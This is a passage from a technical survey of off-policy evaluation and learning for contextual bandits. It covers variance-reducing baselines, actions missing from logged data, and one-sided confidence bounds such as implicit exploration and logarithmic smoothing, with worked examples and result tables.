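Here ‖∇π‖² is the squared length of the gradient of the recorded action's probability. The formula is a weighted average of the losses, in which dividing by π₀² gives rare actions large weights. Joachims and colleagues had written that the standard variance-minimising baseline could not be used, because an off-policy learner cannot draw new actions from its current policy. Gupta and colleagues reply that this average is over actions drawn by the logging policy, so it can be estimated from the log alone.

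Applying the formula to the image experiment requires assuming that the logging policy spread its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes. If gradients are taken with respect to the network's output scores, the best baseline is 0.99 for an untrained network, which gives each class a probability of 0.1. It is 0.67 for a network that gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on every image, although that network's expected loss is only 0.1. Wrong guesses have small propensities and therefore large weights, so a baseline near their loss of 1 removes most of the noise.

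These values are close to the range that worked, so gradient noise is plausibly part of the explanation. Joachims and colleagues were not convinced that it is the main issue in learning from a fixed log, and suspected that the variance of the objective itself might matter more.

Gupta and colleagues tested their baseline on simulated recommendation logs with a simple linear policy, repeating each run 32 times. With batches of 1,024 records, it had the lowest gradient variance and produced policies of considerably higher value than BanditNet or plain IPS at several learning rates. They chose the linear model to make gradient variance easy to measure, so the size of the advantage for a deep network is still unknown.

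### Noise in the estimate

An engineer who wants to measure one policy, and not to train it, has a different use for a baseline. The estimator that Gupta and colleagues call β-IPS subtracts β from each loss and adds it back at the end:

β-IPS(π) = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (δᵢ − β) = IPS(π) + β (1 − S(π))

Rewards work the same way, with r in place of δ. The constant β is the loss assigned to any missing weight, and the worst-case shift is the case β = U.

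If the expected weight is 1, any β fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, so the best β is the one with the least variance. The variance is quadratic in β:

Var(β-IPS) = (1/n) [ Var(wδ) − 2β Cov(w, wδ) + β² Var(w) ]

It is lowest at

β\* = Cov(w, wδ) / Var(w)

This is the slope of a regression of the weighted losses on the weights. If a log's mean weight is too high by chance, the estimator uses the slope to predict the error in the IPS estimate and subtracts it.

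For the advertising policy that shows A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, with non-clicks counted as 1, β\* is 0.897. With 1,000 records, this baseline gives a standard error of 0.0170, compared with 0.0171 for SNIPS, so almost all the gain over plain IPS comes from using a sensible baseline rather than from optimising it.

The best baseline for evaluating a policy can be a bad shift for training one. In the image example, β\* for the network that is right 90% of the time is −0.13. Subtracting −0.13 from every loss makes all the losses positive, so a learner trained on them would avoid the logged actions. Gupta and colleagues note that the best baseline for evaluation need not be the best for training. When they trained on β-IPS with β\*, they computed each gradient from the entire log and let β\* change with the policy. This method reached good policies faster than SNIPS, but the final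 values were similar.

They tested evaluation on simulated logs with between 100 and a million records. β-IPS had the lowest mean squared error in every setting. It was clearly better than SNIPS when the logging policy strongly preferred the best or worst actions, but about level with it when the logging policy was mildly good or mildly bad. They also used real records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop. The average relative error was 10.8% for β-IPS, 11.1% for SNIPS, 11.4% for a doubly robust estimate and 12.8% for plain IPS. The standard deviations for the first three were close to 4 percentage points, so the real data barely distinguish them.

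### Why the additive baseline can replace self-normalisation

Gupta and colleagues proved that β\* gives the lowest error among unbiased estimators with a constant baseline. Their proof did not cover SNIPS, which is biased and could in principle have made up for it with lower variance. Jeunen and Gupta closed this gap in 2026. They assume independent records, rewards and weights that never exceed some fixed limits, and an expected weight of 1. Under these conditions

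MSE(β\*-IPS) ≤ MSE(SNIPS) + O(1/n²)

MSE is the mean squared error, which itself shrinks like 1/n, so the extra term becomes negligible in a large log.

The proof compares SNIPS with a baseline equal to the policy's true risk R. Let D be the average of wᵢ(δᵢ − R), which is the error of the estimator with that baseline. Then

SNIPS − β-IPS with β = R equals D · (1 − S) / S

Both D and 1 − S have mean zero and typical size 1/√n, so their product has typical size 1/n. Jeunen and Gupta show that this difference changes the mean squared error only by a term of order 1/n². In a large log, SNIPS therefore behaves like an additive estimator with β = R, and β\* is by definition at least as good as R. The gap between the two variances is

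(1/n) · Var(w) · (R − β\*)²

The advantage is strict for large enough logs whenever R and β\* differ and the weights vary. R and β\* are equal in some common cases, such as when the logging policy chooses uniformly and the target policy is deterministic, because every weight is then either zero or the number of actions.

Statisticians had reached much the same conclusion earlier. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, points out that for averages with missing data, a regression adjustment including the weight minus 1 always improves on both the raw and ratio versions of inverse weighting, if the propensities are right. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, jointly fit a constant and a multiple of a reward model, and prove that for large logs the result is at least as accurate as IPS, SNIPS and the doubly robust estimate.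 Vlassis, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Control Variates for Slate Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove this for pages with several slots, and with a single slot their optimal baseline is β\*. The 2026 proof adds an explicit rate for the remainder.

In practice an engineer has to estimate β\*, and using the same log for β\* and the final estimate brings back a bias of order 1/n, as in SNIPS. Vlassis and colleagues remove this bias by splitting the log into three parts and estimating the baseline for each part from the next. Two parts would also remove the bias, but the errors of the two halves could then be correlated, and the final estimate might no longer have optimal variance.

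Kallus and Uehara point out that an additive estimate, unlike SNIPS, can fall outside the range of the rewards. Suppose the advertising log has only ten records, five of each advert, and nobody clicks. The mean weight is then 2.125. SNIPS estimates the risk as 1, the highest possible value, but the estimator with β = 0.897 gives 1.12. Kallus and Uehara propose a third estimator, based on empirical likelihood, that stays within the range and keeps the accuracy guarantee. Jeunen and Gupta themselves regard SNIPS as a stable and convenient default for very small logs.

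### Low variance or a guaranteed direction

These variance results all assume that the expected weight is 1. The worst-case shift of Swaminathan and Joachims is meant for logs where missing actions or capped weights break that assumption. The two criteria can then lead to opposite choices of shift, as a two-action example shows.

A logging policy chooses action a 80% of the time and action b 20% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is always 0.9 for a and 0.2 for b. The target policy chooses each action half the time, so its risk is 0.55 and its weights are 0.625 for a and 2.5 for b. The table compares four constants, each subtracted from the loss before weighting and added back afterwards. In the last column, the logging policy always chooses a.

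| Constant | Standard error, 1,000 records, no cap | Average estimate, cap of 1.5 | Estimate if the log never contains b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.033 (β\*) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.433 |
| 0 (no shift) | 0.0008 | 0.510 | 0.450 |
| 0.55 (the true risk) | 0.0138 | 0.620 | 0.725 |
| 1 (worst-case shift) | 0.0245 | 0.710 | 0.950 |

With full support and no cap, all four constants give 0.55 on average. With β\*, the variance is zero because every record yields exactly 0.55. The constant chosen to imitate SNIPS gives a much noisier estimate, and the worst-case shift gives the noisiest.

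The cap leaves a fifth of the target policy's probability unaccounted for. The estimator assigns the chosen constant to that share, and with β\* the result falls below the true risk. Recomputing β\* for the capped weights makes this worse. β\* becomes −0.3 and every record yields 0.45, so the estimate has no variance but is too low by 0.1 on every log. The estimate with the worst-case shift is too high by 0.16, but on average it cannot be too low, whatever the losses of the two actions.

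If the log never contains b, every weight is 0.5. The variance is then the same for every constant and the formula for β\* becomes 0/0, so we can't choose a constant by minimising variance. Yet the estimate ranges from 0.45 to 0.95 as the constant goes from 0 to 1. Only the worst-case shift allows for b having a loss of 1.

The same thing happens during training. When some actions are missing from the log, the gradients of the logged actions' probabilities no longer sum to zero, so the baseline changes the average step as well as its noise. In effect, the learner incurs a penalty of β for each unit of probability it moves to an action outside the log. Sachdeva and colleagues observe that baselines in policy-gradient methods matter for missing support as well as for variance. A baseline tuned only for low variance sets the penalty without regard to how bad the missing actions might be.

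## Logs in which some actions never occur

If a logging policy never chooses an action, the log contains no data on that action's loss, however long the log is. A learner must either assume a loss for the action or avoid it. Sachdeva and colleagues compare several ways of doing this. They note that in a large film or music catalogue, the logging policy may choose from only a small percentage of the items.

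The damage depends on how much probability the target policy gives to unsupported actions, which they call the *support divergence*:

D(π) = Eₓ[ Σ π(a | x), over actions with π₀(a | x) = 0 ]

In the earlier example with actions a, b and c, where the logging policy never chose c, D is 0 for the policy that always chooses a and 1 for the policy that always chooses c.

### Assuming a loss for each missing action

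Sachdeva and colleagues extend IPS with an assumed loss δ̂ for every unsupported action:

augmented IPS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ δᵢwᵢ + Σ π(a | xᵢ) δ̂(xᵢ, a), over actions with π₀(a | xᵢ) = 0 ]

The first part is correct on average for the supported actions, so any bias comes from wrong assumptions about the others:

bias = Eₓ[ Σ π(a | x) (δ̂(x, a) − δ(x, a)), over actions with π₀(a | x) = 0 ]

Suppose an engineer assumes that action c has a loss of 0.6, when its true loss is 0.9. A policy that chooses actions a and c half the time each has a risk of 0.55, but its augmented estimate averages 0.40. The bias is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.15, and a longer log does not reduce it.

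The most cautious assumption is δ̂ = U, the largest possible loss, which Sachdeva and colleagues call *conservative extrapolation*. It adds U times the average unsupported probability in the logged contexts to the IPS estimate. The worst-case shift adds U · (1 − S) instead. These two additions have the same average, because the weights can only account for probability on supported actions:

E[S(π)] + D(π) = 1

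If the lowest possible reward is 0 and the loss is minus the reward, then U is 0. Both added terms are then zero, so plain IPS already gives actions missing from the log the worst possible loss.

On a single log, a flexible policy can avoid every recorded action by picking supported actions that are missing from the log by chance. Conservative extrapolation then adds nothing, while the worst-case shift adds U, so conservative extrapolation does not replace the shift when the log is short.

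### Predicting the missing losses

A less cautious method fits a regression model to the recorded losses and uses its predictions as δ̂, which the doubly robust estimate does automatically. The recorded losses correct the model's errors only for supported actions, so the method assumes that patterns among the recorded actions also hold for the missing ones.

Khan and colleagues show how this can fail, using an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen the featured article at random. They kept only the records that could have come from a policy that showed some users only the articles expected to do well. They then estimated the click rates of policies that showed more of these users the other articles. The regression predictions were too high.

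One suggestion is to replace the single prediction with a range, based on a limit on how quickly the expected outcome can change as the user's features change. With one choice of limit, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case ranges. Researchers can use the log to detect that a limit is too strict, but not to confirm that it holds where data are missing.

Other methods bring in different information:

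- *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) compares people just on either side of a deterministic rule's cut-off, who received different actions. The comparison is only informative near the cut-off.
- Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, predict the value of a new action from its features. A new video thumbnail, for example, may combine a familiar title size with a familiar title position. They assume that the features contribute separately to the reward, except for interactions among a chosen few.
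- Natsubori and colleagues borrow records from other hospitals, countries or groups of users where the missing actions were available. Their estimate is unbiased if a regression model correctly predicts how rewards differ between these places, a condition they do not expect to hold exactly.

Natsubori and colleagues tested their method on records from a video app, removing up to 80% of the 30 videos from the target log. The bias of IPS and the doubly robust estimate grew as more videos were removed, while the bias of their method stayed small. However, a given user's expected reward for a given video was the same in every simulated domain, so the test favoured their method.

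### Restricting actions or policies

A learner can also avoid assuming losses for missing actions by using *action restriction*, which sets the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This removes the bias, but assumes that each context still has a good supported action. If the best action for a user lacks support, the new policy can never choose it, even if the log contains many similar users who liked it. The system must also evaluate the logging policy for every new decision, and after several rounds of retraining it may have to evaluate a sequence of old policies.

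*Policy restriction* allows unsupported actions but limits their total probability, D(π), to κ. It assumes that a good policy exists within this limit. It can still fail if the learner treats the missing actions as having zero loss. In the a, b, c example with the original losses and κ = 0.3, the learner gives c the full 30% and a the other 70%. The resulting risk is 0.41, about twice the risk of always choosing a.

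The learner can't calculate D directly without knowing how often each context occurs, but it can use the recorded propensities to estimate D as 1 − S. If the smallest propensity is 0.01, Sachdeva and colleagues' guarantee requires about 1.8 million records to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% probability. Their proof covers only a policy fixed in advance, whereas a flexible learner can raise S by copying the recorded actions.

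They train under this limit using Lagrange multipliers, which leads to BanditNet's objective. Conservative extrapolation and policy restriction therefore lead to closely related training problems, except that extrapolation sets the subtracted constant to U and restriction lets the engineer tune it.

Tuning is difficult because a validation log lacks the same actions. Sachdeva and colleagues propose MinSup, which estimates the average reward of the actions that the logging policy chose least often and assigns it to the actions missing from the log. This assumes that actions the policy rarely chose resemble those it never chose.

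### What happens as support shrinks

Sachdeva and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10 images and a credit-card dataset. For CIFAR-10, they trained a logging network on 35,000 labelled images for only two passes, and it then classified 57% of the test images correctly. They made its choices less random and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero. The reward was 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. For the credit-card data, they used 20 features as the context and treated the other eight as the rewards of eight possible actions.

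Plain IPS got worse on both datasets as support shrank. With rewards from 0 to 1, it was identical to conservative extrapolation. When Sachdeva and colleagues subtracted 1 from every reward, policy restriction still did well, but plain IPS did much worse because it now gave missing actions the best possible reward instead of the worst.

Action restriction performed poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Regression extrapolation tended to beat conservative extrapolation, and the doubly robust method did well on both datasets. However, the methods that relied on regression did worse when Sachdeva and colleagues withheld input features from the regression model. This did not affect policy restriction, which doesn't use such a model.

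The table shows how policy restriction performed with four ways of choosing the constant. "Full information" uses the true rewards of all actions in the validation data, which a real engineer would not have. The CIFAR-10 results are percentages of test images classified correctly, and the credit-card results are average rewards multiplied by 100. (The original caption calls the CIFAR-10 figures error rates, but random guessing would have an error rate of 90%, so they are almost certainly accuracies.)

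| Unsupported actions | Full information | Regression | Assuming the worst | MinSup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| 43% | 88.4 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| 60% | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 69% | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| 77% | 85.3 | 85.3 | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| 81% | 85.2 | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.7 |
| **Credit card** | | | | |
| 0% | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| 20% | 80.3 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
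| 45% | 79.9 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| 60% | 79.7 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| 75% | 77.8 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 77.8 |
| 80% | 77.4 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.9 |

With 81% of actions unsupported, the logging policy could choose from fewer than two of the ten classes per image on average. Yet the learned policy's accuracy with MinSup was only 3.7 percentage points lower than with 43% unsupported. The network could presumably learn to recognise cats from images that the logging policy had labelled correctly, and then apply that label to images where it had no support. Action restriction would prevent the policy from choosing the label for those images.

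Assuming the worst when choosing the constant reduced performance only slightly until support became very low. At the lowest level of support, performance was 1.7 points worse than with full information on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points worse on the credit-card data. The results are averages over five runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

### Trying the missing actions

If the system can still interact with users, it can find out what the missing actions do by trying them. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, use the log for the actions it covers well and live trials only for the rest. They assume that each action's expected reward is a linear function of the context, with separate coefficients for each action, so records of one action provide no information about another.

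The method keeps a range of plausible rewards for each action and chooses the action whose range has the highest upper limit. This rule is optimistic rather than pessimistic, so it tends to favor an untried action, which has a wide range, until the system has tried it. If the log already gives a good estimate for the chosen action, the system doesn't need to observe its reward again. A second version also skips a trial when the logged action's weighted reward is higher than the most optimistic estimate for any action. This can skip useful trials, because a large weight can raise a low reward above that estimate, as when a weight of 10 turns a reward of 0.3 into 3.

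They prove a bound on the *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. Up to constant factors, the first version's regret is at most

ε(T − T′) + √((K − L)T′)

T is the number of decisions, T′ is the number of live trials, and the log provides reward models for L of the K actions, with errors of at most ε. The first term grows in proportion to the number of decisions that rely on the log, so an inaccurate model keeps causing losses. The second term grows more slowly than the number of trials.

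Tran-The and colleagues simulated a problem with 20 actions, 12 of which were treated as logged. They made reward models for those 12 by adding a little noise to the true coefficients, not by fitting them to logged data. The second version needed only about 20% as many live trials as learning entirely online, but this reduction depends on having very good models already.

They also compared their methods with policy restriction, which they did not test in live trials. Policy restriction had the lowest average reward at every level of support in the simulation, and the highest error on three classification datasets. It did worst even when every action had support, so missing actions can't fully explain the gap.

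### Whether assuming the worst is too cautious

These results look less favourable to policy restriction than those of Sachdeva and colleagues, perhaps partly because the missing actions were chosen differently. Tran-The and colleagues removed actions at random in each context, so a missing action was as likely to be the best as any other. Sachdeva and colleagues removed actions that a partly trained logging policy rated as unlikely to be good. They argue that this is realistic because companies collecting data avoid actions that would annoy users. The Yahoo results fit this argument, because the regression model overestimated the value of articles that the simulated policy was designed to withhold.

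New actions are different, since they may be missing from the log only because they did not exist yet. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) reserved places for new and rarely watched videos in a live experiment on a large short-video platform. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it lost its reserved place and had to compete with the others. Over three months, 48% more videos than in the control group went on to receive at least 10,000 further positive responses, and 54% more went on to receive at least 10 million. A system that gave unfamiliar videos the worst possible score would have missed many of these successes.

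A platform can try unfamiliar videos with little loss of viewing time. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, reserved one place for such videos on a platform with billions of users. Positive responses to fresh videos rose by 2.52%, while total viewing time fell by 0.12%. In both experiments, the system selected videos that suited each user's history, so the results do not show that a randomly chosen new video would do well.

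The benefit of choosing new actions is less clear without live trials. In tests on simulated data and video-app records, Kishimoto and colleagues found that policies trained with the doubly robust method never chose a new action. Policies trained with their own method did, and earned about the same overall reward. Choosing new actions may matter to people who make new videos, but the tests do not show that users were much worse off when policies avoided them.

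The policy learned from such logs also depends on how heavily mistakes are weighted. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, studied a rule used in Dane County, Wisconsin, to flag arrested people at risk of committing a violent crime if released before trial. The rule is deterministic, so in the 1,891 cases, people of the same kind always received the same flag. The researchers looked for a rule that would do well under the worst outcomes consistent with the data. Their method safely classified more people as lower risk when they gave little weight to avoiding a new violent crime, but kept the existing rule when they gave it a lot of weight.

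The right amount of caution also depends on how long the new policy will run. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) argue that a pessimistic policy suits a short deployment, because it competes well with any policy that the old data cover sufficiently. They prefer an optimistic policy for a longer deployment, because what it learns from early trials can improve many later decisions.

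## Upper bounds that use the one-sided error of importance weighting

A learner that is cautious about missing actions can still be misled by chance in the actions that were recorded. The worst-case shift helps here too, because it limits the large errors of importance weighting to one direction. When every loss lies between −1 and 0, no record can raise the estimated risk, but a single record with a large weight can lower it a lot. The estimate can therefore be far too low, but never more than 1 too high.

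Suppose a logging policy chooses some action 1% of the time, and the action always has a loss of −0.1. A target policy that always chooses this action has a risk of −0.1. In a log of 100 records, each appearance of the action has a weight of 100.

| Times the action appears | Chance | Estimated risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0 | 0.1 too high |
| 1 | 37.0% | −0.1 | none |
| 2 | 18.5% | −0.2 | 0.1 too low |
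| 3 or more | 7.9% | −0.3 or less | at least 0.2 too low |

The estimate can be at most 0.1 too high, but with the most extreme log it would be −10. A learner that minimises estimated risk can choose a bad policy if the estimate for that policy is too low, so a pessimistic bound needs to correct only low estimates.

Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023) built their analysis in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* on this asymmetry. Earlier guarantees mostly relied on textbook inequalities that treat errors in both directions alike, which made the margins larger than necessary. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini advise never using two-sided inequalities for importance-weighted estimates, at least when rewards are nonnegative (equivalently, when losses are nonpositive).

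### Implicit exploration

Their estimator, *implicit exploration* or IX, comes from earlier work on online learning. It adds a small constant γ to every propensity:

IX(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / (pᵢ + γ)

The effect resembles that of a logging policy that had explored every action a little more, hence the name. Since π₀/(π₀ + γ) = 1 − γ/(π₀ + γ), the average estimate is

E[ IX(π) ] = R(π) + γ C(π), where C(π) = Eₓ[ Σₐ π(a | x) · |δ(x, a)| / (π₀(a | x) + γ) ]

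C(π) is never negative, so the estimate is too high on average, which is the safe direction. The formula also covers actions outside the support. For such an action, the added term is π(a | x) · |δ(x, a)|, which cancels the action's contribution to the risk and gives it a loss of 0, the worst possible.

The learner picks the policy with the lowest IX estimate from a list of N candidates. With probability at least 1 − η, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies, for every candidate π\*,

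R(π̂) − R(π\*) ≤ log(2N/η) / (γn) + 2γ C(π\*)

The proof handles the two directions separately. The first half states that, for all candidates at once,

R(π) ≤ IX(π) + log(N/η) / (2γn)

This margin doesn't contain a variance or a largest weight. To see why, let z = w|δ| be the size of one record's weighted loss. Because π|δ| is at most 1, the record's IX contribution is at most z/(1 + γz) in size, which is at most log(1 + 2γz)/(2γ). Proofs of this kind bound the average of an exponential, which is usually very large when the weights are large. Here the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves 1 + 2γz, whose average is at most 1 + 2γ|R(π)|. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives the margin for one policy. Adding up the failure probabilities of N policies changes log(1/η) to log(N/η).

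The second half limits how far the estimated risk of π\* can exceed its true risk. Without this limit, the guarantee could be useless. Aouali and colleagues give the example of an estimator that returns 0 for every policy. With losses between −1 and 0, it never understates a risk, but its estimates can't be used to choose between policies because they are all the same.

Because the margin in the first half is the same for every candidate, the learner can minimise the estimate without a penalty. This learner does not favour policies that avoid the log, unlike POEM with a strong variance penalty. An IX estimate is at most 0 for any γ, and a policy that avoids the log scores exactly 0, so the learner ranks it below any policy that could have produced a logged action with a negative loss.

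With 1,000 candidates, 100,000 records and η = 0.05, the γ that Gabbianelli and colleagues recommend is about 0.0103, and the guarantee becomes 0.0103 × (2C(π\*) + 1). Suppose the best policy earns an average reward of 0.1 from actions that the logging policy chose 20% of the time. Then C(π\*) is about 0.48, and the learned policy falls short by at most 0.020. If the logging policy had never chosen those actions, the limit would be 0.21, which is more than the best policy's reward, so the guarantee would be uninformative. The guarantee does not depend on the propensities of any other actions, whereas most earlier guarantees required a minimum propensity for every action in every context.

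In the same setting, the margin in the first half is 0.005. The variance-based bound for a list of 1,000 policies had a margin of 0.017 with a cap of 10 and a variance of 1. With a cap of 1,000 and the same variance, that margin would be 0.26, while the IX margin would stay at 0.005. This comparison somewhat overstates IX's advantage, because the IX estimate already includes an upward bias of γC(π).

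Gabbianelli and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of letters with 26 classes. A correct guess always earned a reward, and each kind of wrong guess earned one with its own fixed probability. They built 20 logging policies, from nearly uniform to nearly deterministic, and tried 20 parameter values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 for each method. IX and a version that raised small propensities to a minimum value both did well for most values. Another method, which penalises each policy by the sum of its weights over all actions, was much more fragile. Some propensities were as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so even a tiny penalty coefficient produced an enormous penalty.

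They do not claim that pessimism is the only good strategy. Other researchers had shown that greedy and even optimistic rules meet the same worst-case standard in the simplest problems, those without contexts. The advantage of pessimistic rules is that their guarantee improves when the log covers a good policy well.

### Which changes to the weights are conservative

Several other adjustments have the same one-sided effect. Sakhi and colleagues state the condition that each record's adjusted contribution must lie between its original weighted loss δw and 0. The estimate is then, on average, at least the true risk, with or without full support.

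The table shows five adjustments applied to one record. The target policy gives the recorded action a probability of 1, and the action's propensity is 0.05, so the record's weight is 20.

| Adjustment | Contribution of the record | Setting | Loss −1 | Loss +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | δπ/p | | −20 | 20 |
| Cap | δ min{M, π/p} | M = 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Propensity floor | δπ / max{p, τ} | τ = 0.1 | −10 | 10 |
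| Implicit exploration | δπ / (p + γ) | γ = 0.05 | −10 | 10 |
| Exponential smoothing | δπ / p^α | α = 0.9 | −14.8 | 14.8 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | −(1/λ) log(1 − λδπ/p) | λ = 0.1 | −11.0 | 11.0 (mirrored) |

Every adjustment moves the contribution towards 0. With a loss of −1 this raises the estimated risk, so the estimate is conservative. A loss of +1 has the opposite effect, and the lower estimated risk makes a rarely tried action look better than the evidence supports. This is the clipping gap of the 2015 argument, and it appears with any method of reducing the weights.

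Logarithmic smoothing needs a separate formula for positive losses. For a loss of +1 with weight 20, the printed formula is undefined at λ = 0.1, because it takes the logarithm of 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1. At λ = 0.01 it gives 22.3, which exaggerates the weighted loss of 20. The last entry in the table therefore uses (1/λ) log(1 + λw), which shrinks the contribution as the other adjustments do.

London and Sandler use the propensity floor and never mention a shift, but their notation contains one. They define the risk as 1 minus the expected reward and estimate it by

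1 − (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / max{pᵢ, τ}

For a loss of 1 − r, whose maximum is 1, this is the worst-case shift with the 1 added back, so the floor raises the estimated risk.

Some adjustments fail the condition for small weights. The *harmonic* correction replaces w by w/((1 − λ)w + λ). With λ = 0.95, it reduces a weight of 20 to 10.3 but raises a weight of 0.5 to 0.51, so a negative loss with that smaller weight counts for more. Raising the whole ratio π/p to a power below 1 also increases weights below 1. Exponential smoothing avoids this by applying the power only to the propensity.

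Aouali proposed exponential smoothing because a hard cap on the weights can keep a learner from ever leaving the logging policy. In his example there are 100 actions, whose expected rewards fall evenly from 0.1 for the first to 0.001 for the last. The logging policy picks action 50 with probability 0.95 and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. A policy that always chooses one of those other actions gives it a weight of 1,980. A cap of 100 shrinks the estimated reward of the best action from 0.1 to about 0.005, while action 50 keeps nearly all of its 0.051, so the learner stays with action 50.

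Exponential smoothing does better only with a well-chosen α. With α = 0.9, the best action's estimate averages 0.047, still below action 50's. With α = 0.933, which follows the rule Aouali uses in his experiments, it averages 0.060 and exceeds action 50's. Even then, a log of 50,000 records contains each rare action only about 25 times, with two or three rewards for the best of them, so the learner's choice among them would depend largely on chance. With the cap, the learner misses a real improvement, but the data barely support a choice among the alternatives.

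### The logarithmic-smoothing bound

Sakhi and colleagues worked in the opposite order from most earlier authors. Instead of choosing an estimator and then looking for a bound, they derived a bound for every adjustment that meets their condition and asked which adjustment makes it smallest. A version of the bound that uses only averages and squares favours a cap on the whole product w|δ|, which is ordinary clipping only if losses are 0 or −1. A version that uses all higher powers as well favours the unadjusted weights, and its formula contains a new estimator:

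LS(π) = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/λ) log(1 − λwᵢδᵢ)

For a policy fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − η,

R(π) ≤ ψ( LS(π) + log(1/η) / (λn) ), where ψ(x) = (1 − e^(−λx)) / λ

The function ψ(x) never exceeds x, so dropping it leaves a valid, slightly looser bound.

Let h be one record's weighted loss, wδ. Since h is never positive, 1 − λh is at least 1. The ratio (1 − λh)/(1 − λE[h]) has mean 1, and so does the product of n such ratios from independent records. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds 1/η with probability at most η. When it does not, taking logarithms and solving for E[h] shows that E[h] is at most the right-hand side above. The same bound holds for the risk, which is at most E[h] because any missing actions have losses of zero or less.

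With positive losses, the first step fails because 1 − λh could be zero or negative. For the same reason, the argument also excludes doubly robust estimates, whose correction terms can be positive or negative. Sakhi and colleagues leave that case open.

For small λ, the estimator is close to IPS plus λ/2 times the average squared contribution, so it includes something like POEM's variance penalty. But it never exceeds 0, whatever the value of λ. It behaves like a soft cap at about 1/λ. Its variance is at most 1/(λn), even though single contributions have no fixed limit.

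Sakhi and colleagues also prove that their bound is never looser than the IX bound with γ = λ/2. The settings in the table satisfy γ = λ/2, and both bounds have the same margin. The record contributes −11.0 under logarithmic smoothing and −10 under IX, while the true weighted loss is −20.

The choice of λ matters more than this comparison shows. In the advertising example with 100,000 records, the policy that always shows advert B has a true risk of 0.90 when a non-click has a loss of 1. With η = 0.05 and the common choice λ = 1/√n, logarithmic smoothing gives a bound of 0.910, which is looser than the 0.906 from the variance-based bound for a single policy. With λ = 0.011, which suits the spread of these weights, logarithmic smoothing gives 0.905. The common choice is too small when rewards are rare, but the proof requires λ to be fixed before anyone sees the logged data, so an engineer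 would have to guess a better value from past data.

### PAC-Bayesian bounds

The bound above covers one policy, but a learner usually chooses from infinitely many. The covering number in Swaminathan and Joachims' theorem accounts for this, but nobody can compute it for most realistic policy classes. *PAC-Bayesian* ("probably approximately correct" Bayesian) bounds replace it with a measure of how far the learner has moved from its starting point.

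The approach treats a policy as a probability distribution over fixed rules, each of which picks one action in each context. The learner chooses a distribution P, the *prior*, before seeing the log, and may choose any other distribution Q, the *posterior*, after seeing it. To act, the policy draws a rule from Q and follows it. The bound is looser when the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q, P) is larger. This divergence is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on rules that are unlikely under P. If P and Q are normal distributions over a rule's parameters with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ².

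The guarantee doesn't require the prior to be true, so the word "Bayesian" is a little misleading. A poor prior only loosens the bound. The logging policy is a natural choice of prior because it existed before the data were logged. The penalty then keeps the new policy near the logging policy unless the data justify a move.

The margin in London and Sandler's bound of this kind grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ. With 100,000 records, η = 0.05, a divergence of 10, an estimated risk of 0.5 and a floor of τ = 0.1, the margin is 0.22. With a floor of 0.01 it is 2.3, so the bound doesn't constrain a risk that lies between 0 and 1.

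Sakhi and colleagues' version needs an estimator that is linear in the policy, because the proof averages over the rules in the lottery. They therefore move the target probability outside the logarithm:

LS-LIN(π) = −(1/n) Σᵢ (π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / λ) log(1 − λδᵢ / pᵢ)

With probability at least 1 − η, for every lottery Q at once,

R(π_Q) ≤ ψ( LS-LIN(π_Q) + (KL(Q, P) + log(1/η)) / (λn) )

Here π_Q is the policy that Q defines. With the same divergence and number of records, and λ = 1/√n, the margin is 0.041. Unlike POEM, the learner optimises the guarantee itself, because it minimises the estimate plus KL(Q, P)/(λn).

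### Evaluation, selection and learning tests

Sakhi and colleagues tested the bounds on logs made from classification datasets. The correct label earned a reward with probability 1 − ε and any other label with probability ε. In the first test, which used a dataset with 18 classes and ε = 0.2, they bounded the risk of a nearly ideal policy using data collected by a faulty one. The table shows the distance between each bound and the true risk, as a fraction of the true risk.

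| Records | Self-normalised bound | Variance-based bound | IX | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| 1,024 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 0.226 | 0.213 |
| 4,096 | 0.472 | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

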